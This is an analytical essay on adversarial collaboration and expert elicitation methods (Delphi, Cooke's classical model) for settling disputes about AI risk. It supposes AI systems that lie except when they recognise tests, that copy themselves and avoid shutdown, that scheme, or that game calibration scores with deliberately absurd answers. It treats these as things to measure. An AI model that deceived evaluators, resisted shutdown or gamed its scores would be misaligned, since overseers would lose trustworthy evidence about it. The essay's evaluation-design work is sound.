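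Supporters of either theory can still keep most of it. They had agreed to test where each theory places consciousness in the brain, because nobody could easily test the mathematics at the centre of the theories. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could respond by changing the location and keeping the mathematics. Supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the results. Kahneman had predicted that participants in this programme would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. That seems a little harsh here, since a convenient interpretation can also be correct, but his account would lead one to expect such a response.

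The two sides' agreement on a test also did not satisfy other researchers. Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the study in 2023 and complained that it had not specified exactly where in the brain it would test each prediction. The New York Times (2025) reports that he then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Two camps can agree on a test that a third considers irrelevant. In AI safety, a developer and its best-known critics could similarly agree on a fair test but choose the wrong danger to test for.

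The need for agreement can make a test less relevant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a different collaboration on consciousness, explains that researchers look for experiments for which every theory makes a prediction. To make one, a supporter may have to add assumptions that the theory doesn't require, and then has little confidence in the prediction. The experiment may also test something peripheral. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) continues the original dispute with a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, again with supporters among the authors.

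### What participants say afterwards

Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). They heard back from 29, who represented 13 projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

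Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine only under particular circumstances. Serious conflicts were rare. Most rated the work better than their other research and none rated it worse, but they were judging their own papers. The arbiters' observations are more informative. They had seen which choices each team would have made alone, and thought those choices would have led to confident and contradictory conclusions.

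Adversarial collaborations often show that both sides had exaggerated. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, compared three hypotheses: that conservatives are slower to update their beliefs on evidence, that political extremists are, or that neither group is. Across two studies with 6,181 participants, the effects were small and depended on how the researchers asked the question, so the results did not strongly favor any side.

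All of the survey's respondents had finished or nearly finished their projects. People who had given up did not reply, so the survey probably makes the method look easier and friendlier than it is. Isch and colleagues also suspect that researchers avoid adversarial collaborations when they doubt their theory will survive. They suggest recruiting a theory's peripheral supporters if its main supporters refuse. An AI developer with private doubts about a safety assessment would have the same reason to refuse an adversarial collaboration, so a refusal would give outside evaluators some evidence of those doubts.

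### People worried and unworried about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the method to AI risk. In an earlier tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. Some readers thought the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for worrying about AI.

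Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this explanation in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and had one-to-one video calls every two weeks in which each had to summarise the other's views. By the end both groups could describe the opposing arguments well.

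The question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, and did not mention anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement, at least among these 22 people.

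#### Measuring a crux

The participants and organisers collected about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. To rank these, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much a person should expect to learn from the answer to each one. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at p. They think there is a probability c that the answer to the crux will be yes, which would change their estimate to p₁, while a no would change it to p₀. The value of the crux is

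c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(x, p) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)) measures the size of the change from p to x. In one example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will show they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, her estimate rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. This crux is worth about 2% as much to Alice as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That sounds tiny, but it was about as good as most of the worried group's best questions.

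The table gives the median answers to some of the questions, all of which will be settled by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
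| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Progress towards technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Faster US economic growth | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

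The question about dangerous capabilities was the most useful for bringing the two sides together. Sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while worried participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of AI's power, made no difference to the typical member of either group.

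Sceptics could hardly have expected to update much, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The wording of the cruxes may also have hidden some disagreement. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a case that only technically counts.

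For each group, one of the most valuable questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. This makes sense if the peers would be responding to new evidence. But if everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a mistaken consensus could last a long time.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group gave a median probability of 40% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They differed greatly on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the worried group's median date at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed, but speed is what matters when deciding how cautious to be now. The collaboration did much more to identify where the groups disagreed than to bring them to agreement.

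### Language models as organisers and as opponents

AI could reduce the work that adversarial collaboration takes. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help settle a dispute about how people perceive crowds (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, June 2026). People overestimate the share of faces in a display that belong to an ethnic minority. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when that group is a minority in their own community.

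The models extracted and organised the competing claims and drafted experiments. The human researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered studies, which found that people do overestimate it more in that case. When the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. This is a better outcome than most participants in Isch and colleagues' survey reported, but there was no comparison group without AI, so the camps may have converged because the question was narrow and the data were clear. Mellers and colleagues present the study only as an illustration, and suggest that an AI organiser may also make the process seem fairer because it looks impartial.

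*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) also replaced the human opponents with AI agents, each defending one of three theories of how people sort things into categories. In GCM, people compare a new item with remembered examples; in RULEX, they learn rules and exceptions; and in SUSTAIN, they form clusters and add new ones when needed. The agents turned their theories into computer models, worked out where the models' predictions differed, and proposed experiments. A program chose the experiment expected to give the most information and used simulated results to update the probability of each theory. The agents then interpreted the results, criticised each other, and revised their models for the next round.

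Chandramouli and colleagues generated the data from one of the three theories, so they knew which theory the system should identify. Without noise, it always identified the right one. They then made a fraction of the simulated responses random. The system still identified GCM every time, even with 40% random responses, and usually identified SUSTAIN, except at 40%. But it could not identify RULEX when more than 10% of responses were random, and it tended to prefer a wrong theory.

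They suspect that the model-writing tool, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, was better at writing the other two kinds of model. RULEX had an advocate that could propose experiments, as its rivals did, but all three sides depended on the same tool. An outside observer could easily have thought the contest was fair.

### Can a model foresee its cruxes?

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, found that models are bad at saying what would change their minds, so a developer who asks two AI agents this may not get a useful answer. They had a small OpenAI model forecast 59 basketball games, nine times each, and looked for factual questions on which its forecasts disagreed. Before one game, the model had suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over questions such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

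To measure the difference, they pooled the predicted and actual cruxes for each game and grouped those that meant the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels at random. The result is so far below chance because predicted cruxes resembled each other much more than they resembled actual ones. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the gap by about a third but did not increase the overlap. Open models from other developers had the same problem. A model was at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than the cruxes of another model's.

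Reading a single forecast afterwards worked much better than asking in advance, but still missed many cruxes. Comparing all nine forecasts revealed about 28 cruxes per game, and the number was still growing. All of these counted equally, so many may have been trivial. A larger model might also predict its cruxes better. People may struggle to predict theirs too, since Kahneman and Treisman sincerely misjudged what would change their minds. With a model, though, researchers can instead run it many times on a safety question and see what the favourable and unfavourable assessments disagree about. This will not reveal an assumption the model makes in every run.

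### When no experiment is available

Many disputes about alignment have no decisive experiment. McQueen and Müller, a philosopher and a physicist, propose a version of the procedure for such cases, in which an advocate defends a theory and a critic attacks it:

1. They identify the theory's weak points and try to agree on what would answer the critic's concerns.
2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory they can and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects misunderstandings.
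3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the advocate checks that they are relevant.
4. The advocate replies using only ideas already in the theory's published form. They repeat this and the previous step as often as necessary.
5. They finish when the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has answered an objection, or when the advocate concedes that the theory needs changing.

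Neither side has to abandon its overall position, which rarely happens anyway. Limiting the advocate to published ideas helps expose the kind of retreat Kahneman described, because anything the advocate adds counts as a revision. McQueen and Müller developed the procedure by criticising each other's theories about consciousness and physics. In one case they found that a theory linking consciousness to quantum mechanics needed surprisingly complicated dynamics even in a minimal example.

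So far these two projects are almost the only evidence for the template, and both involved the people who wrote it. The template is also better at testing whether a result is new than whether it is true. If the advocate answers every objection easily, McQueen and Müller don't consider the result worth publishing, but a safety team should want a record of which objections failed. An advocate who judges whether objections are relevant might also reject the one that challenges the whole framework. McQueen and Müller treat a neutral mediator as optional, but a safety assessment should probably require one.

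### An alignment dispute, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a model to be more honest, and its rate of lying on an honesty test falls from 20% to 2%. One group of researchers thinks the model has become more honest, while another thinks it has learned to recognise honesty tests.

After restating each other's views, the two groups might agree that their dispute depends on how often the trained model lies when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. They ask an outside evaluator to test both the original and the trained model on replays of 1,000 real conversations in which the truth is known, much as Williams and colleagues did to forecast misbehaviour. Suppose the original model lies in 20% of these too, so they are about as difficult as the test. The evaluator also includes a control, a model trained to lie except when it recognises a test. Before the trained model's results arrive,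 both groups sign the following table.

| Result | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| The trained model lies in less than 4% of replays | The training carried over to realistic conversations |
| It lies in 4% to 12% | The training carried over partly, and each group may propose another experiment |
| It lies in more than 12% | The training worked mainly on the test, and nobody may cite the test score as evidence of honesty |
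| The control model appears honest | The method can't detect the problem, so no other result counts |

With 1,000 replays, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for a true rate of 2% and about 1 point for a rate of 12%, so chance is unlikely to change the conclusion by more than one row.

If the trained model lies in 15% of replays, its defenders can't explain this by saying that the replayed questions are harder, because the original model's results already rule that out. If it lies in only 2%, the sceptics might say that it recognised the replays as tests too. This reply is convenient but could be true. To keep using it, they would have to propose a further test, perhaps searching the model's internal activations for a signal that separates tests from real use. If the signal is strong in the honesty test and absent from the replays, their explanation becomes much less plausible.

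Even if the sceptics concede, the two groups may still disagree about whether the same training will work on a much more capable successor, and no safe experiment can settle that today. They could use McQueen and Müller's procedure, taking as the theory the claim that honesty training will carry over to the successor. A sceptic would first defend the claim as well as possible, perhaps by arguing that the training changes a general disposition and that more capable models generalise better. The sceptic would then object that a more capable model might detect replays that present models can't. If the advocate has no published answer, they have to revise the claim, for example by limiting it to new models that fail a fresh test of whether they can recognise replays. Nobody would know whether the successor was honest, but the developer would have a specific condition to check before relying on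 the old result.

### Copies of one model as opponents

A developer with enough computing power could run thousands of such collaborations between AI agents, probably copies of the same model. Copies can behave like opponents, as Miao and colleagues' AI analysts did when given opposite beliefs about immigration. An agent with an assigned position might be as good as a committed human at finding experiments that could count against the other side, and most of the benefit Kahneman got from adversarial collaboration came from finding such experiments.

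A concession from a copy of a model is weaker evidence than one from a human researcher. When a researcher gives up a view after defending it for twenty years, the evidence was probably strong. An agent that received its view in a prompt ten minutes earlier has no reputation to lose and may yield to a fluent argument, or it may refuse to yield because it was prompted to hold firm. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence unless it results from an experiment they agreed on, as in Chandramouli and colleagues' simulation.

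Copies also share errors, as even models from different companies often do. If both agents assume that an honesty test measures honesty, neither will propose checking it. The failure with RULEX was similar, because the agents argued for different theories but relied on the same faulty tool. Developers could measure this weakness by planting a mistake that a particular model usually overlooks and seeing whether a copy assigned to the opposing side finds it. They could then repeat the test with a different model or a person who really holds the opposing view.

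Rewarding AI agents for reaching agreement would be a poor way to train them, because they could learn to choose easy tests. Rewarding each agent for accurately predicting the agreed experiment's result would be safer, but only for disputes that an experiment can settle. For other disputes, AI agents could prepare the claims, objections and possible cruxes, and people who actually disagree could decide which of them matter.

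## Expert elicitation: asking many experts and weighting their answers

A regulator may need a number before opponents can agree on an experiment, or when no experiment is possible. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting such numbers from experts and combining them. Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that people use it when existing data and models can't answer the question, so there is usually nothing to check the answers against.

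Expert elicitation tries to answer a question, whereas an opinion poll measures what a population believes and so counts every respondent equally. People running an elicitation choose experts for what they know, define the question precisely enough that everyone answers the same one, ask how uncertain each expert is, and decide in advance how to combine the answers. For example, a poll might ask a thousand AI researchers whether they worry about scheming, while an elicitation might ask twelve of them to estimate, with a range, in how many of 10,000 specified tasks a model will disobey an instruction.

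### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known early procedure, the Delphi method. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. Experts answer separately, and the organisers never reveal who gave which answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) explains a version with four questionnaires. The organisers report the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend or change their answer. The group's final answer is a statistic, such as the median.

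Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Later rounds let people correct a misreading of the question or learn something only one panelist knew. But they don't fix a mistake most of the panel shares. If the middle half of a panel puts a risk between 1% and 5%, someone who said 30% has to justify it and someone who said 3% doesn't, even if 30% is closer to the truth.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converge markedly from round to round. This could mean that good information has spread, or only that people with outlying answers grew tired of justifying them. After the first round the answers are no longer independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement between Perrin's contemporaries about Avogadro's number. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, calls conventional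 Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". A safety panel could still use the rounds to collect arguments, provided it keeps and reports the first answers.

Early Delphi studies also collected single-value estimates. In *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Aspinall (2006) considers this a critical weakness, because people consult experts when uncertainty is substantial, and a single value doesn't show how large that uncertainty is.

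### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts before using their answers. Along with the questions of interest, the experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon find out. In one elicitation on food-borne illness, the organisers told experts that US inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and asked how many were positive. The answer was 200. Experts aren't expected to know the exact number, but a good one should give a sensible range.

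Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the method in detail. For each question, an expert gives three quantiles. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These quantiles create four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities

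p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

#### The calibration score

After M seed questions, the organisers count the fraction of true values that fell in each interval, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and calculate

T = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

T is zero if the fractions match the stated probabilities and grows as they diverge. For a perfectly calibrated expert, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a T at least this large.

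With ten seed questions, an ideal expert would have half a true value in each outer interval. Since that is impossible, the best achievable result is 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four intervals.

| True values in the four intervals | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
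| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The expert in the last row was 90% sure of each range, but the true value fell outside eight of the ten. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, particularly because the chi-squared approximation is poor with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

#### The information score and the weight

An expert could get a decent calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also rewards precision. The organisers take a range wide enough to contain every expert's answers, with some room to spare, and work out what share of it each of the expert's four intervals covers (r₁ to r₄). The information score for that question is

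I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

which they average over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads their probability evenly over the whole range. For a percentage, where the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. Suppose expert A has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, B has 0.39 and 1.15, and C has 0.000005 and 2.5. The products are 0.46, 0.45 and 0.00001, so A and B each get about half the weight and C gets none. C was the most precise, but precision can't make up for very poor calibration, because calibration scores vary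 by many orders of magnitude and information scores usually vary by less than a factor of 20.

The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead is a common mistake. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities, whereas averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

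Most experts do badly on these tests. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had a calibration score below 0.05. Only 6.7% of the combined panels scored that low, including panels that weighted everyone equally. Combining experts therefore improves calibration a great deal, however they are weighted.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

Weights chosen to fit the seed questions naturally do well on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether they also do well on others. Researchers usually never learn the true answers to the questions of interest, so they have to hold back some seed questions for the test. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be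 chance.

In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke objected that removing one question tilts the weights towards experts who got that question wrong. In a later example of his, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts deserve the same weight, and their average forecast is 50%. But if a tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight on the remaining tosses, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A missing head also gets only 32%, so the weighted forecast always does worse than a 50% forecast. Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 large studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

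Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weights on 33 newer studies. For each study, they set the weights using every possible set of about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

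They won because their forecasts were more precise. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is alarming. But ten seed questions leave only two for the test, which is too few to reveal much overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time would still capture both answers 36% of the time. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might also prefer a wide range to a narrow one that is slightly more often wrong, and the combined score doesn't account for that preference.

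Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and his co-authors compared the best single predictions from each method. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as combining their distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining distributions instead of averaging single guesses.

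Performance weights also help more when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. Their combined score was about 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it was below 0.5. The differences between experts seem to be real. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, the gap between the best and worst members became much smaller. The dispute about performance weights continues, partly because some critics doubt that a short test can measure expertise.

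#### Gaming the calibration score

Clemen also asked whether the method rewards honest answers to each question, and it doesn't always. Suppose an expert is confident that all ten true values lie inside their ranges, five on each side of the median. Their calibration score would be 0.55. If they deliberately give one absurdly high answer and one absurdly low one, they can end up with one true value below its range, one above, and four on each side of the median within the other ranges, which raises the score to 0.83. Cooke's scores reward honesty only in the long run, over many questions.

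Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and finding statistically accurate experts are different goals. In his example, two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, using probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard score for individual forecasts rates the second higher, even though the second's stated probabilities are badly wrong. Cooke considers this a reason not to use such scores. But the second forecaster is more useful to anyone who has noticed the pattern, because they can tell from each forecast whether it will rain.

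Human experts probably rarely spoil their answers on purpose, because they would have to know which ones were right. But a model rewarded thousands of times for its calibration score could learn to include a few absurd answers without anyone intending it. A developer who wants to train a model on seed questions would do better to score each answer with a proper scoring rule and keep Cooke's score as a check.

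### An erupting volcano and buried nuclear waste

In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated people for several months because of an eruption that never fully developed. Scientists had argued in public, and their field lost credibility. This experience led Aspinall and a colleague to propose using Cooke's method in the next crisis. That crisis came in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on nearby Montserrat became active after about 400 years of inactivity. Scientists there were the first to use a formal elicitation procedure in a volcanic emergency.

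*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how it worked. A scientific committee usually met every six months. Its members studied monitoring data, computer models and similar volcanoes, then gave probabilities for perhaps 10 to 30 events over the next year, such as a large collapse of the lava dome. The organisers used Cooke's method to combine the answers, then used the combined probabilities to simulate the risk to people in each part of the island. This gave residents a figure, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by the volcano in the next year, that they could compare with other dangers.

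The committee later checked 110 of its probabilities against events, using

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / baseline's Brier score),

which is positive when the forecast beats the baseline. Of these forecasts, 75 concerned events that could have killed people, and 83% of those beat an uninformed baseline. This is good evidence that the experts knew something. It is weaker evidence for the weighting, because Aspinall and Wadge do not compare it with equal weights, and an uninformed baseline is not hard to beat. Nobody has died from the volcano since June 1997, but Aspinall and Wadge also admit that few, if any, of the authorities' decisions can be directly linked to specific advice from the committee.

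Montserrat suited the method well because the same volcano kept producing new events, which gave the scientists feedback on forecasts much like their next ones. A US panel had no such feedback when it considered the chance that people might accidentally drill into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste store deep in the salt beds of New Mexico, during the next 10,000 years. Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991), in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, explain that the organisers relied on judgement because no experiment, observation or model could show what future societies would be like.

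Four teams, each with four members from the physical, social or political sciences, described possible futures. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, one team (Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues) put the probability of accidental intrusion between 1% and 25%. The organisers also elicited separate judgements about what society would be like, whether warning markers would survive, and whether surviving markers would deter anyone. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes using these judgements to obtain an intrusion rate that changes over time. Splitting the question this way at least shows people which judgement they disagree about.

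The licensing rule avoids most of these judgements. According to a briefing by Tracy (2019), it requires applicants to identify all the deep drilling in the surrounding region over the previous 100 years. Anyone can check that figure, and two applicants should get the same answer. But the rule avoids disagreement about the future by assuming that a century of drilling is a fair guide to the next 10,000 years. AI regulators could easily do something similar by requiring a count of past incidents, which would be simple to verify but might be a poor guide to a much more capable system.

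### Forecasts of existential risk

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest test of experts on threats to humanity. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, but neither group persuaded the other much. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, and also written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This improves on Delphi, which encourages outliers to explain themselves but doesn't reward good explanations.

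According to a machine-generated summary on Longterm Wiki, the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. These 38 were in effect seed questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* aims to use them to test whether short-term accuracy is related to beliefs about long-term risk.

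The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Weights based on accuracy across all the questions would therefore not favor either group much. But experts did better on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that later happened, while superforecasters had given it 9.7%.

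So the choice of seed questions largely determines whom to believe. Someone who thinks AI risk depends mainly on how fast AI improves will want to use the AI questions, which favour the experts, while someone who thinks it depends on whether societies usually contain new dangers might prefer the questions on bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The data can't show which questions to use. Giving the experts' median 10% of the weight and the superforecasters' 90% produces a risk of about 0.6%, and reversing the weights produces about 2.7%. Both figures are high enough to justify a lot of precautions.

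The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks specialists for forecasts about AI. A standing panel is a good source of seed questions because its early forecasts resolve while its members are still making new ones. The 38 questions came from one group at one time, so a single surprise, such as faster progress on several benchmarks at once, could have affected many of the answers. Repeated rounds would show whether the same people keep forecasting well when the surprises are different.

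### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Developers also ask their own employees for judgements. Bowkis and colleagues note that people might form an overall safety assessment implicitly, through surveys of research staff, and cite Anthropic as an example. In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic has reported asking staff how much a model speeds up their work and whether it could replace a junior researcher. The answers are evidence about whether the model is close to automating AI research.

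It is sensible to ask these people because they use the model every day, often on problems that no benchmark covers, and may notice a weakness that an outside evaluator would miss. But if nobody tests the respondents on seed questions, the survey is closer to a poll than to an elicitation. The respondents also work for the company that wants to release the model, talk to the same colleagues, and may all be impressed by the same demonstration.

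People can be quite wrong even about their own productivity. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is not evidence about current models. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to test staff before relying on their estimates.

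A developer could easily test respondents' judgment when it surveys staff about whether a model could replace a colleague. Before the survey, it could pick 15 tasks that it is about to time with and without the model, and ask each respondent for 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of the time saved on each task. After timing the tasks, it could report how the survey's answers change when people whose estimates were good get more weight. If nobody's estimates were good, the developer should report that too.

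### Language models as the experts

Language models remove one of the method's main constraints, the number of seed questions an expert can answer. Human experts get tired, so Hanea and Nane recommend a minimum of only 15 for a typical one-day workshop, whereas a model can answer thousands. More questions make the calibration test much stricter. If 100 true values fall 10, 40, 40 and 10 across an expert's four intervals, the proportions are the same as for the best expert in the earlier table, but the calibration score drops from 0.83 to 0.03. The expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time, and the ten questions in the earlier table were too few to show this.

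However, seed questions for models have to be about unpublished results or future events, because a model may have memorised published ones. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for language models, uses future events for this reason.

Some recent studies are elicitations, though they aren't called that. For example, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of survey experiments. Its predictions were consistently too high, which Cooke's method would handle badly because it weights experts' answers but never adjusts them. A developer with enough past results should correct such a bias before calculating weights.

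Weights can't correct a bias that the whole panel shares. For example, all five of Bansal and colleagues' models tended to underestimate large changes. Cooke's weights also don't account for correlated errors, because he scores each expert separately. If a panel contains ten copies of a model and one human, all with the same score, the copies get 91% of the weight, though they contribute little more than one opinion. It would be better to combine the copies into a single expert before calculating scores or weights.

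A panel of models is therefore most useful as an addition to a human panel. It could answer every seed question, draft ranges for the humans to criticise, and identify where the humans' reasons conflict. The organisers should collect the humans' answers before showing them the models' output, or the human panel will lose whatever independence it had.

### Seed questions for alignment

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they come from the same subject as the question of interest or an adjacent one, and by whether they concern the future or the past. Future results from the same subject are best, and past results from an adjacent subject are a last resort. Suppose the question of interest is how often a developer's next model will deceive its users.

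| | Result not yet known to anyone | Result known but unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | How often will the model deceive users about its tools in its first month? | How often did the previous model do so? |
| Adjacent subject | By how much will a new training method reduce sycophancy? | In how many of 50 models did auditors find a planted flaw? |

All of these are practical. Williams and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour could supply dozens of questions for the first row, and automated researchers produce new results for the second every day. But if we want to know whether a superhuman system will scheme, even the questions in the first row are about an adjacent subject, and we have no better ones to replace them.

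Cooke's method is also hard to apply to whether a system is scheming, because it works with quantities, such as a rate or a score, and this is a yes-or-no question. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it needs many more seed questions and has seldom been used. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two kinds of question, because they see no reason to expect people who are good at one to be good at the other. A panel could instead estimate a quantity, such as how often a system would take a specified harmful action if it had 10,000 chances, but people would still have to decide which action and which chances matter.

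There is some direct evidence that skill at one estimation task does not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between quantities, meaning how much learning one quantity should change the estimate of the other. Two studies are not many, but a safety assessment needs both skills. Bowkis and colleagues worry particularly about combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated, and an expert who gives excellent ranges for fifty honesty scores may not know how likely all fifty tests are to fail together. A panel should therefore also answer seed questions about dependence, such as how often a model that passes one audit despite a planted flaw also passes a second.

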